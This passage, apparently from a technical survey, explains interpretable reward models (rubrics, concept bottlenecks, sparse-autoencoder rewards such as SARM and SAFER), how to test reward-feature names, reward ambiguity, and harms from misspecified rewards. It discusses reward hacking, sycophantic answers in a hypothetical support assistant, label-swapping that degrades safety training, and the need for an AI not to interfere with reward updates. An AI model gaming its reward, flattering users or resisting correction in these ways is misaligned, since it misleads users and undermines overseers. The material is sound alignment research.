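For the customer whose video calls freeze, a rubric might give 0.4 for naming the right router setting, 0.4 for telling him that his plan is too slow for several calls, and 0.2 for being polite. The candid answer meets all three criteria and scores 1. The flattering answer scores 0.6, and the operator can see which fact is missing, whereas a truth score of 0.3 would have shown only that something was wrong.

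Developers can use an existing language model as the grader instead of training a reward model. They still have to write the criteria and have the model grade every answer. If training samples eight answers to each prompt and the rubric has ten criteria, the grader must give 80 verdicts per prompt. Developers can also automate writing the criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a method called QuRL that extracts criteria for each question from web pages.

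The evidence on performance is favourable, though it comes from varied tasks. One team covered by the survey used automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open questions, and this worked better than either reward alone. Another team wrote criteria that penalise spurious steps in a mathematical argument, which a check of the final answer would miss. Rubrics are also used well beyond chat. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists their use in evaluations of research replication and high-stakes professional reasoning, and in tasks that involve images.

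Rubrics written for individual prompts are easy to read but hard to track over time. "Names the right router setting" applies to one kind of question, so an operator can't plot its average over a year. The operator can instead label every criterion with a broader category, such as truth or courtesy, and track the categories, or add a few criteria that stay the same for every prompt. The operator also has to record which grader produced each score, because a new version of the grader can apply the same criterion differently. The text of a criterion shows only what the grader was asked to judge, so finding out what its scores depend on requires testing.

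### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts from the input, then predicts the final result from those concepts alone. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) applied this design to rewards in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*. Their model has ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability.

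The model takes a prompt and an answer encoded by Llama-2 7B. For each concept, it predicts a score and a variance, which measures the score's uncertainty. A second small network sets the ten weights from the prompt, and the reward is again the weighted sum of the scores. An operator therefore sees much the same information as with ArmoRM, plus how uncertain each score is.

The labels are comparisons too. For each pair of answers, an annotator decides which is better overall, which is more helpful, which is more truthful, and so on. This takes eleven judgments per pair, while an ordinary reward model needs one. Laguna and colleagues tried to reduce this work by using the model to select which labels to collect, 320 at a time. Their best selection rule, expected information gain, selects the labels likely to reduce the model's uncertainty most. It raised the accuracy of the concept scores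 faster than selecting labels at random. Choosing the concepts with the highest variance made little difference. Accuracy on overall preferences was about the same under every rule.

A developer can't use these results to estimate how much accuracy is lost by adding a bottleneck. The language model GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and the researchers calculated the overall preferences as a weighted sum of those same labels, so the ten concepts fully determined the preferences. Real customers may prefer an answer for reasons that none of the ten covers, and a bottleneck would have to omit those reasons or represent them some other way.

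The second possibility is known as leakage. Laguna and colleagues train the concept scores to match the labels and to predict the overall preference at the same time. Suppose customers like answers that use their first name, and none of the ten concepts covers this. The model can predict their choices better if it raises the "helpfulness" score slightly whenever an answer contains the name. The reward is still computed from ten named scores, but the helpfulness score now partly measures whether the answer uses the customer's name. Preference training has less opportunity to cause leakage in ArmoRM, because the scores are already fixed when the gate starts learning. Researchers have proposed ways to measure leakage, but as the title of *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) suggests, they are still debating when it does harm.

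Laguna and colleagues criticized ArmoRM because some of its attributes are redundant, its ratings are spread unevenly over the datasets, and Wang and colleagues never tested the individual attribute scores. Its underlying model had also already been trained on the same preference data. Laguna and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they replaced Llama-2 with Llama-3, which had probably been trained on UltraFeedback. Llama-3's internal activations already matched the concepts so closely that acquiring more labels gave little or no improvement, so an experiment on that model would have made the labels look unnecessary.

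### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

All the designs so far need someone to think of the features first. A sparse autoencoder instead extracts features from a language model's internal activity, and people or other models then try to name them.

While a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, few of which mean anything by themselves. The autoencoder tries to rebuild this list, h, from a small selection of features:

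z = TopK(W_enc(h − b)), ĥ = W_dec z + b.

The encoder matrix W_enc turns the activity h into scores for a very large number of features. TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the pattern of activity for one feature, and adding up the patterns of the remaining features gives the reconstruction ĥ. The offset b is also learned. Training reduces the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².

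A small example uses a layer with only two numbers, h = (2, 1), no offset, and three features whose patterns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). If the encoder uses the same patterns, the features' scores are 2, 1 and 2.2. With K = 1, only the third feature is kept, and the reconstruction is 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.76, 1.32). The squared error is 0.16, about 3% of the squared length of h. Keeping only the second feature would give a squared error of 4.

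Because only a few features may be active at once, training favours patterns that recur across many texts, and these are more likely to match something a person can recognise. Autoencoders can enforce this sparsity in different ways. Those described in *SteerRM* (2026), for instance, do not fix the number of active features, K, and their training instead adds a penalty, λ‖z‖₁, for the total strength of the active features.

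### SARM

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduced SARM, a reward model with a sparse autoencoder inside it. They objected that models like ArmoRM require expensive ratings of every attribute, and that a score such as "helpfulness" is itself opaque.

They first trained the autoencoder on about a billion tokens of ordinary web text. They used activity from the middle layer of a Llama-3 model at only the last token of each sequence, because they wanted features that reflect the meaning of a whole passage rather than single words. The autoencoder has 16 times as many features as the layer has dimensions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that is 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer.

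They then built the reward model. They discarded the upper half of the language model and the autoencoder's decoder, and connected the encoder to a linear head, which is a list of one weight per feature. The reward is

r = Σ w_i z_i.

The reward is again the weighted sum, with each feature's activity z_i as its score φ_i. It depends only on the features. Training applied the Bradley–Terry rule to about 80,000 ordinary comparisons and used no attribute ratings.

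During this second stage the encoder stayed frozen, but the language model's layers below it kept learning along with the head. The encoder's input can therefore change, and with it the kinds of text that activate a feature. Zhang and colleagues named the features once training had finished, so the names describe the final model. Operators who retrained the lower layers on new comparisons would need to check the names again, even with the encoder unchanged.

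#### Names and weights

To name the features, Zhang and colleagues ran SARM on RM-Bench, a set of comparisons it had not trained on, and collected the passages that activated each feature. They gave these passages to GPT-4o, which wrote a short explanation for each feature and rated how consistent its passages were from 1 to 5. Some features almost never activated, so they got no name. The named features include the following.

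| Feature | Name | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 58353 | Calculations and programming | +0.00080 |
| 60427 | Ethical considerations | +0.00071 |
| 13950 | Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 |
| 17289 | Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 |

The signs are what a developer would hope for, but the examples fit some feature names better than others. The examples for feature 17289 include advice on deleting evidence of a theft. The examples for "ethical considerations" include a warning never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also a chatbot's stock closing line inviting further questions. A sentence about reusable code is listed under both "calculations and programming" and "general advice".

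A figure in the conference version of *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traces a score to features named "compliment", "profanity" and "bypass restriction". One example for "profanity" is a sentence in which someone decides to stop swearing. The examples for "compliment" are about praising other people and cities. The support assistant's operators would want to know whether it is flattering the customer, and a feature that responds to praise as a topic could mislead them.

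Other teams report the same mixture. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) examines two features that separated its classes of solution well. One responded cleanly to mathematical symbols, while the other responded to words like "remember" and "must" but also to common function words, and the paper calls the second feature's interpretation only suggestive. *SparseRM* (2025) describes a relative of SARM that keeps only the features most related to a preference. On a test of truthful answers, four of its top ten features related to judging whether a statement is correct, including one for "WRONG, untrue remarks".

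#### Accuracy and cost

Zhang and colleagues tested SARM on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to the benchmark used for ArmoRM. In the last row of the table, a randomly initialised layer of the same size replaces the trained encoder.

| Model | Overall | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM-4B | 73.6 | 68.5 | 42.5 | 63.9 | 91.3 | 96.0 | 79.6 |
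| Skywork-Llama-8B | 71.8 | 69.7 | 40.6 | 60.1 | 94.2 | 94.1 | 71.7 |
| ArmoRM | 66.5 | 65.7 | 41.9 | 66.1 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 66.3 |
| SARM-4B, random encoder | 68.4 | 65.7 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 88.9 | 88.2 | 64.9 |

SARM-4B scored higher overall than every other model compared, including an ordinary reward model with 70 billion parameters (72.2) and GPT-4.1 (72.3). Its lead over Skywork comes largely from one category, Ties, which covers questions with several correct answers. Without Ties, SARM-4B averages 72.4 and Skywork 71.7. SARM-4B scored 2.9 points lower than Skywork on safety. The SARM versions built on a smaller Llama model scored only 62.5 and 64.2 overall.

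The random encoder lost 5.2 points, so the autoencoder's training evidently helps. The experiments lack an ordinary reward model cut off at the same layer and trained on the same comparisons, which would isolate the effect of the readable features. The results give no sign of a large loss of accuracy, but they are weak evidence that readability improves it.

On the smaller model, the researchers also varied the autoencoder. The overall score was 62.5 with activity from the middle layer, but only 36.2 with activity from layer 7 of 28. The score barely changed with the number of features or with K, the number active at once. It stayed between 62.5 and 63.9 as the number of features rose from 8 to 32 times the size of the layer, and between 62.0 and 62.9 as K rose from 48 to 240. Developers could therefore choose both numbers to make the features easier to name.

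Training took little compute by the standards of the field. The autoencoder took 40 hours on a consumer graphics card and the reward model 40 hours on a data-centre one. The labelling work shifts from rating answers to interpreting features, which GPT-4o did automatically. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the features may not correspond to concepts people care about. For example, a company that wants to reward admitting uncertainty may find that no feature represents that behaviour.

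#### Changing a preference through one weight

Since the reward is a sum, multiplying a feature's weight by c changes the reward for an answer by (c − 1)w_i z_i, which is zero if the feature is inactive. Zhang and colleagues used the safety questions in RM-Bench to find the feature whose activity was most associated with the chosen answers, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored the answers in RewardBench 2.

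They compared the good answers to safety questions with all other answers, including the bad answers to the same questions. Rewards for the good answers clearly rose, while rewards for the rest hardly changed. Rewards for answers with the feature were mathematically certain to change, so the experiment's contribution was to show that the feature was active mostly on the intended answers in a benchmark they had not used to choose it.

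The test covered only one feature, and nobody trained a language model on the altered reward to see whether it behaved more safely. A feature that detected only the usual wording of a refusal could have produced the same result, since good answers to dangerous questions are often refusals. A policy trained on that reward might learn to sound as if it were refusing.

#### Autoencoders for existing reward models

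SARM requires developers to build a new reward model, but they can also leave an existing one unchanged and study it with an autoencoder. SteerRM also corrects the model while it runs. Its developers write pairs of answers that differ only in format or style, find the features that respond to the difference, and suppress them without retraining. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses autoencoders in a similar way on reward models whose preferences change when someone rewords an answer without changing its meaning. The paper notes that the work on SARM did not address this problem.

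An autoencoder added afterwards gives a less complete account of the reward. In the two-number example, 3% of the activity was missing from the reconstruction. An existing reward model calculates its score from the full activity, so whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct can still affect the reward without appearing under any feature. SARM avoids this because its head receives nothing except the features. (*Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a more radical use of internal features, in which readings of a model's own activity become the reward it trains on.)

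### A linear reward without names

A reward written as R = Σ w_i φ_i can look more readable than it is. André Barreto, who led the work on successor features, has since used this formula for a reward model whose features nobody needs to name. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes this model, which is meant to adapt to individual users. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a single reward for everyone leaves many of them dissatisfied whichever answer it favours.

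In their reward-feature model, all users share the features, and each user h has a separate list of weights:

r_h = Σ w_{h,i} φ_i.

Developers fit the features and the raters' weights together, using ordinary comparisons marked with an anonymous number for each rater. For a new user, they freeze the features and fit only the weights, a simple statistical problem that takes a few dozen comparisons. Raters never have to explain their choices, which the researchers consider an advantage because people often can't. Labelling costs little, and for a given number of comparisons, the researchers' error bound is lowest when each one comes from a different rater.

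They tested the model on simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The model did not receive these properties and had to learn its own features. With 32 learned features and ten comparisons from each new user, it predicted their choices about 70% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten examples in their prompts, did no better than chance. In a more realistic test, the simulated users were existing reward models trained on real people's preferences. The reward-feature model in most cases matched or beat models that did not distinguish between raters.

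So the features work, but comparisons alone can't make them readable. Suppose the support assistant's reward contains 0.40 × truth + 0.20 × approval. Define two new features, u = truth + approval and v = truth − approval. Then

0.40 × truth + 0.20 × approval = 0.30u + 0.10v

for every possible answer. The two versions make identical predictions, so no set of comparisons could favour the one with sensible names. The same holds for any number of features. Any invertible mixing of them gives equally good features, provided that each user's weights change to match. In ArmoRM, the ratings prevent this by tying each score to a named attribute. In SARM, the limit on active features favours some mixtures over others, which helps with naming but doesn't guarantee that the names will be right.

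Barreto and colleagues suggest that a linear reward should make each feature's contribution easier to interpret, and that developers could add hand-made features for qualities such as safety and factuality. The added features would have names from the start, but the learned ones would not. An operator could record every user's weights on the learned features and notice that they had changed, but could not say what the users or the system had come to value more.

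### The designs compared

The last column shows whether anything can affect the reward except through the features. Even when nothing can, a feature may respond to something other than what its name describes.

| Design | Who names the features | When | How many | Can the score bypass them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Developers and the makers of the rating datasets | Before training | 19 | No, but the weights change with the prompt |
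| Rubrics | A person or language model that writes the criteria | Before grading, often for each prompt | Varies by prompt | No, but the grader may respond to things outside the criterion |
| Concept bottleneck (Laguna and colleagues) | Developers | Before training | 10 | Not directly, but other information can leak into the concept scores |
| SARM-4B | GPT-4o | After training | 65,536, with at most 192 active per answer | No, but features without names also count |
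| Autoencoder added to an existing reward model | Researchers or a language model | After training | Depends on the autoencoder | Yes, through activity it fails to reconstruct |
| Reward-feature model (Barreto and colleagues) | Nobody has to | Never, unless developers add named features | 32 in the main comparisons | No, but the learned features have no names |

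## Testing whether a reward feature means what its name says

Most of these designs give the operator named features, and the operator has to decide whether to believe the names. The operator can test whether a name is accurate on new cases, whether changing the feature changes the reward as one would expect from its name, how much of the reward the named features explain, and whether people predict rewards better when they know the features.

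### Accuracy on new cases

To test a reward feature's name, an operator collects answers that were not used to choose it. People who know only the name judge which answers should score high, and the operator compares their judgments with the actual scores.

The test set needs answers that separate the named quality from whatever usually accompanies it. Suppose the support assistant's feature "statements true" really responds to a confident tone. If 90% of ordinary answers are either true and confident or false and hesitant, the score will agree with the name 90% of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations, agreement drops to 50%, the same as chance. A real case is OpenAI's reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which also rewarded something its name did not mention.

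*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* describes features that seemed to track good reasoning. The researchers took solutions that language models wrote during GRPO training, with rewards between −1 and 3. They labelled 1,000 solutions with rewards of at least 2 as good reasoning and 1,000 with rewards of at most 0.5 as bad reasoning. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's activations on these solutions.

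The researchers used the silhouette score to measure how well the features separated the two classes. The score is near 0 when classes overlap and near 1 when they form distinct clusters. It was 0.005 for all the features together, but 0.79 for a subset the researchers had selected because each feature in it helped to tell the classes apart.

The classes also differed in simpler ways. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones, and the median length was 1,211 words for good solutions and 453 for bad ones. The researchers therefore tested how well simple classifiers could separate the classes without the autoencoder. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random good solution above a random bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that used only words and phrases reached 0.84. One that used only length, the boxed answer and whether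 the reasoning section ended properly reached 0.70. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text barely separated the classes, even after similar feature selection, so the 0.79 came largely from fitting and selecting features on the same 2,000 solutions.

The paper concludes that the separation mostly reflects whether a solution is complete, but this explanation is less certain than the general warning. The figure of 0.70 has an uncertainty of ±0.20, and the text classifier still reached 0.83 after the researchers removed words related to the answer's format, so other differences in wording also matter. The results come from single runs, and a simple classifier's success doesn't prove that the autoencoder's features rely on the same cues. A more direct test would compare sound and unsound solutions that are all complete.

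Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for safety features in reward models trained on about 102,000 comparisons. They scored each autoencoder feature by

s_i = (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻) / (h_i⁺ + h_i⁻ + C),

where h_i⁺ is the feature's total activity on preferred answers, h_i⁻ is its total on rejected ones, and the constant C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then read passages that activated the top features, explained each feature and rated its relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The researchers kept 32 features with a rating of 5.

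To check GPT-4o's ratings, people rated 500 randomly chosen features using the same kind of material. They gave the same rating as GPT-4o for over 80% of the features and never differed by more than 2 points. This is good agreement about which features concern safety, but nobody had to predict how a feature would respond to new text.

Some of the descriptions are puzzling. The top feature, number 1472, has a score of +0.59, so it is more active on the preferred answers, which are mostly the safer ones. Yet GPT-4o described it as capturing harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. Feature 11702 is named "harmful or unsafe content" and is more active on rejected answers, but GPT-4o and a person both explained it as capturing text that urges people to avoid harm. In one of its examples, the rejected answer is a refusal to explain how to stab an enemy from behind in the video game *Dark Souls*.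 The feature may therefore respond to excessive caution. If so, an operator who trusted the name would react to a rise in its activity by looking for dangerous answers, when the assistant had become too reluctant to help.

### Effect on the reward

A feature's name also implies how the reward should change when the feature changes. Suppose an operator corrects the false claim in the support assistant's flattering answer and leaves the praise alone. The truth score should rise from 0.3 to 1 and the reward by 0.28. The name fails the test if the reward stays the same, or if a change of tone alone produces the increase.

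Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, began with a less direct method that requires no editing. They used a public dataset of 160,800 pairs of conversations in which people had marked the more helpful or harmless one. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every conversation for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were targets, and the other 17 were "spoilers" that the reward model might learn by accident, such as eloquence. The researchers then fitted the regression

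r = α + Σ β_τ t_τ + ε.

Here r is the reward, t_τ is 1 if the conversation has feature τ and 0 otherwise, α accounts for differences between prompts, and ε is the residual. The coefficient β_τ, which they call the feature imprint, is the difference in reward between conversations with and without the feature when the other labels are the same. They calculated imprints for an open reward model with 435 million parameters, before and after its developers trained it on this dataset.

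| Label | Imprint before | Imprint after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| More positive sentiment | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Refusal | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Breaks privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 |
| Honest | −0.26 | −0.17 |

Training mostly moved the imprints in the intended direction, though eloquence and a positive tone still raised the reward a good deal. The negative imprint for honesty doesn't establish that the model lowers the reward for honesty itself, because the regression compares existing answers, and the dishonest ones may differ from the rest in ways that none of the labels cover. An operator should test this directly by editing some answers and measuring the effect on the reward.

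Revel and colleagues also measured alignment resistance, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected answer higher. It fell from 43% to 26% with training, but the model went from right to wrong on 8% of all pairs. Some of the model's errors may reflect poor human choices. Where GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured one answer, they agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training, but in only 34% of those it got wrong both times. The labels favoured neither answer in 73% of all pairs.

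For their third measure, alignment robustness, they did edit the answers. They had another language model, Mistral 7B, reword a random 1% of the pairs while trying to preserve their meaning. The reward model's agreement with human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Among five features tested, only sentiment had a significant effect. The odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by a factor of 1.13 when rewording made the preferred answer less positive, and by a factor of 1.12 when it made the rejected answer more positive. A factor of 1.13 would raise an 8% chance of error to about 9%.

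The effect is small and depends on an unreliable label. Revel and colleagues had two smaller language models relabel part of the data. Their labels largely matched GPT-4 Turbo's for harmlessness, but in some cases were uncorrelated with them for sentiment and eloquence.

An operator can also change a feature inside the reward model. Shi and colleagues multiplied the activity of one safety feature by five while the model scored 20 safety pairs and 20 ordinary chat pairs. The average reward for the preferred answers rose by 1.04 in the safety pairs and by 0.02 in the chat pairs. As with the similar experiment on SARM, the result mainly confirms that the feature was active in the safety pairs and had a positive effect there. Twenty pairs of each kind is also a very small sample.

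Their larger experiments changed the training data. They scored each pair by how much more the preferred answer activated the safe features than the rejected answer did, and how much less it activated the unsafe ones. They then swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the highest-scoring pairs and trained a new reward model. The table gives the smaller model's results on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench when the answers were swapped in 5% of the pairs.

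| How the researchers chose the pairs | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No pairs swapped | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

The researchers used the safety features to damage safety without hurting chat performance. Swapping 0.5% of the pairs, about 500, lowered the safety score to 83.1. They also tried to improve the data by removing the lowest-scoring pairs. Removing 4% worked best, raising the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. These gains are modest, since removing pairs at random gave the smaller model scores between 91.2 and 93.0.

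The swapping experiment is strong evidence that the 32 features together identify comparisons that teach a reward model about safety, but it doesn't test whether each feature's name is accurate. The calculation uses only each feature's activity and whether it counts as safe or unsafe, so exchanging the names "data privacy" and "avoiding stereotypes" wouldn't change any result.

### Completeness

Completeness is the share of the variation in reward that the named features explain. It is best to measure it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, because a reward model may give higher scores to all answers to some questions, and training depends on which answer scores higher. If d is the actual difference in reward within a pair and d̂ is the difference that the named features predict, then

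completeness = 1 − Σ(d − d̂)² / Σd².

Suppose three pairs have actual differences of 0.12, −0.30 and 0.20, and the named features predict 0.10, −0.20 and 0.25. The squared errors add up to 0.0129 and the squared differences to 0.1444, so completeness is 1 − 0.0129/0.1444, or about 91%. Operators should fit the predictions on one set of answers and measure completeness on another, since a regression with enough features can fit almost anything. Revel and colleagues report the imprints of their labels but no measure of completeness, so we can't tell from their results how much of the reward lies outside the 19 labels.

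ArmoRM and SARM calculate the reward from their features alone, so the full set of features always explains 100% of the reward. The percentage is informative only if the operator leaves out features whose names haven't passed the accuracy test. In SARM, the features without names would then count as unexplained.

Named features can explain nearly all of the variance in a reward and still miss a serious loophole. Suppose an unlisted phrase adds 0.5 to the reward but occurs in only one answer in a thousand, and the variance of the reward is otherwise 0.05. The phrase adds about 0.00025 to the variance, so the named features could explain 99.5% of the total and miss the phrase entirely. Training could then make the phrase common. The largest individual errors are therefore worth checking even when completeness is high.

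### Use

Feature names are supposed to help people predict what the system will be rewarded for. To test this, an operator can show new pairs of answers to two groups of colleagues and ask which answer in each pair gets the higher reward. One group also receives the features' names and weights. It should not receive the features' scores for the new answers, because its members could then calculate the rewards without relying on the names. A third group can receive the same list with the names shuffled.

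The features fail the test if the first group does no better than the second, or if shuffled names work just as well. They fail in a more dangerous way if people become more confident without becoming more accurate. The test need not be large. If each group judges 200 pairs and accuracy is 62% without the features and 74% with them, the difference is about 2.6 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. The human ratings that Shi and colleagues collected can't replace this test, because the raters judged relevance to safety and did not predict rewards.

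### Reward ambiguity

An operator may be unsure of the features' weights even when every feature is named correctly. Suppose that in every training comparison, one answer is true and courteous, the other is neither, and people prefer the first 65% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry rule, the weights for truth and courtesy must add up to about 0.6, but the comparisons don't determine how that total is divided between them.

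| Weight on truth | Weight on courtesy | Preference for true and courteous over neither | Preference for true but curt over false but courteous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 65% | 65% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 65% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 65% | 35% |
| 0.9 | −0.3 | 65% | 77% |

All four rewards fit the training comparisons equally well, a problem called reward ambiguity. More comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish them. The rewards score responses differently when the assistant has to choose between truth and courtesy.

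In real data, features usually overlap only partly, which makes the estimated weights imprecise. The variance inflation factor measures this imprecision. It equals 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features explain. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, the factor is 5.3, so the variance of each estimated weight is 5.3 times what it would be without the overlap. Revel and colleagues removed features with a factor above 5, a standard practice that makes the other estimates more stable. But the estimates for the remaining features then include some of the effect of the removed ones. If an analyst left courtesy out of the example, truth would get an imprint of 0.6 in every row, including the row where truth earns no reward.

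In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein try to reduce the ambiguity by having a person test explanations of the reward during learning. Their example is a self-driving car that has seen drivers stop for people walking dogs but has never seen a dog alone. It might have learned to stop only for pedestrians with dogs, for any pedestrian or dog, or for every object, including a plastic bag. All three rewards fit the training drives, but the first would let the car drive into a dog that is alone.

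The method begins with pairs of example runs in which one run ranks above the other. From these it calculates how probable each possible reward is, and then repeats the following steps:

1. A tester picks a situation from the training data and asks the agent to explain its most probable reward there. The agent gives the reward and how much each feature contributes.
2. If the explanation looks wrong, the tester either supplies the right contributions or chooses the better of two explanations, the second of which comes from another plausible reward.
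3. The agent recalculates the probabilities, favouring rewards whose explanations fit the tester's answers. It stops when its explanations pass in all the chosen situations.

If the explanation of a car's stop for a pedestrian with two dogs shows that the dogs contributed almost nothing, the tester can see the mistake in a familiar situation, without having to think of testing with a dog alone.

If a reward is a weighted sum of features, its gradient (how fast the reward changes with each feature) is the list of weights, so one correct gradient explanation removes all the ambiguity. Each choice between two random explanations removes half of the remaining possibilities on average, so seven choices remove over 99%. Explanations that give only the size of each contribution are less useful because they don't show whether courtesy, for example, is rewarded or penalized.

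Mahmud and colleagues tested the method in five small simulated tasks. Extra example runs stopped helping the ordinary methods after 128 when the reward was a weighted sum, and after 1,024 when it was a neural network, because the new runs contained the same coincidences. Explanations did help. For example, in one task an agent collected coins and avoided enemies, whose colours were fixed during training but changed in the test. The ordinary method earned an average of 0. An agent trained with choices between gradient explanations earned 29.1 out of a possible 29.3, but only 17.7 in the worst case.

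The theory assumes that the tester's choices are always correct, and the paper describes no human participants in the experiments. Judging the contributions of a few features such as "dog" and "pedestrian" is also much easier than judging those of SARM's 192 active features. Once the agent has learned from the tester's verdicts on certain situations, passing a test in those situations is weak evidence of accuracy, so an independent test would need new ones.

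### When the reward leaves something out

A reward can pass all four tests and still omit something people care about. The completeness test measures how much of the reward the named features explain, not how much of what people want the reward covers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, argue that omissions of the second kind can do unlimited harm. Their argument starts from four premises:

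1. People care about L attributes of the world and want more of each.
2. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point, more of one means less of another.
3. The reward covers only J of the attributes, and J is less than L.
4. The AI raises the reward as far as it can and cares about nothing else.

If the process settles, every omitted attribute therefore ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could increase the reward further by moving a little of the resource from it to a rewarded attribute.

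This may still be a good outcome if the rewarded attributes are valuable enough, so the argument for harm needs two more premises. The first is that each further unit of an attribute adds less value for the resources it uses, and this return eventually approaches zero. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do serious damage. The full theorem has a more general condition, roughly that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Under that condition, whichever J attributes are rewarded, optimisation ends below any given level of human welfare if the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough.

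Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four values. The squares of these values can add up to at most 100, so each further unit of a value uses more of the 100 than the last. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. The numbers below show one way this could go if no value can fall below 0 and the system starts with high diversity and well-being, then shifts resources evenly.

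| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility first rises and then falls below its starting value, while the reward keeps rising. With a minimum far below 0, the loss could be much larger.

The premise about unlimited optimisation is the easiest to dispute. Developers can stop training early, and in this example stopping midway would give the best possible result. Rohin Shah praised the paper in his Alignment Newsletter for formalising several important ideas. In the same issue, he said he doesn't much like the view that the risk comes from AI systems maximising the wrong reward, but added that his was probably a minority opinion. NeurIPS's summary of the reviews (2020) includes a concern about whether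 the results apply to current real-world settings. The premise about competition also matters, because an omitted attribute that uses none of the same resources need not suffer. However, many things a support assistant could do for a customer compete for the customer's time and attention.

One of the three remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to make the AI keep every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in reward is a real gain. This is hard when nobody has a list of the omitted attributes. It can also prevent improvement. Diversity and well-being use 98 of the 100 units at the start of the example, so revenue and engagement quality could not grow if they were held constant.

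In the second remedy, people update the reward at regular intervals or switch the AI off. This guarantees nothing if the AI may destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in reward. If the AI wastes nothing, people can ensure an improvement by rewarding the J attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource. In the example, these are revenue and engagement quality until all four values reach 5. If the system went past that point, people would have to reward diversity and well-being instead. The updates must be fast enough relative to the AI's changes, and the AI must not interfere with them.

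Combining the two approaches works best in the model. At each update, people reward the attributes with the highest and lowest return on resources, and the AI holds the others constant. The AI might first balance revenue against diversity, bringing both to 5, and then do the same for engagement quality and well-being, which gives the maximum utility of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best possible outcome if the utility and cost functions are regular enough.

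The people in this model can see all four attributes, including the two that the reward omits. An operator who measured only the two rewarded attributes would see both improve throughout, while utility fell from 20 to 14.1.

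## How values change while a system keeps learning

The recommender in that example lowered people's welfare even though its reward never changed. In a system that learns from its users, the reward, value predictions, policy, stored notes and the meaning of its reward features can all change. Each of these changes would look different to an operator.

### The feature weights

Suppose the support assistant adjusts its feature weights to fit customers' ratings, and customers give higher ratings to replies they enjoy reading. Over eight weeks the weights move steadily from (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) to (0.30, 0.25, 0.45). The two answers about the internet plan keep the same feature scores throughout.

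| Week | Weight on problem solved | Weight on truth | Weight on approval | Candid answer earns | Flattering answer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.840 | 0.720 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.363 | 0.263 | 0.790 | 0.746 |
| 4 | 0.350 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.740 | 0.773 |
| 6 | 0.325 | 0.288 | 0.388 | 0.690 | 0.799 |
| 8 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.450 | 0.640 | 0.825 |

The preference between the two answers flips when the candid answer's advantage on truth equals its disadvantage on approval:

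0.7·w_true = 0.8·w_approval.

After t weeks, w_true is 0.40 − 0.01875t and w_approval is 0.20 + 0.03125t. Substituting these into the equation gives 0.28 − 0.013125t = 0.16 + 0.025t, so t = 0.12/0.038125, or about 3.15 weeks. At that point, the weight on truth is still larger than the weight on approval (0.34 compared with 0.30). An operator who waited for the approval weight to exceed the truth weight would react only after week 4.

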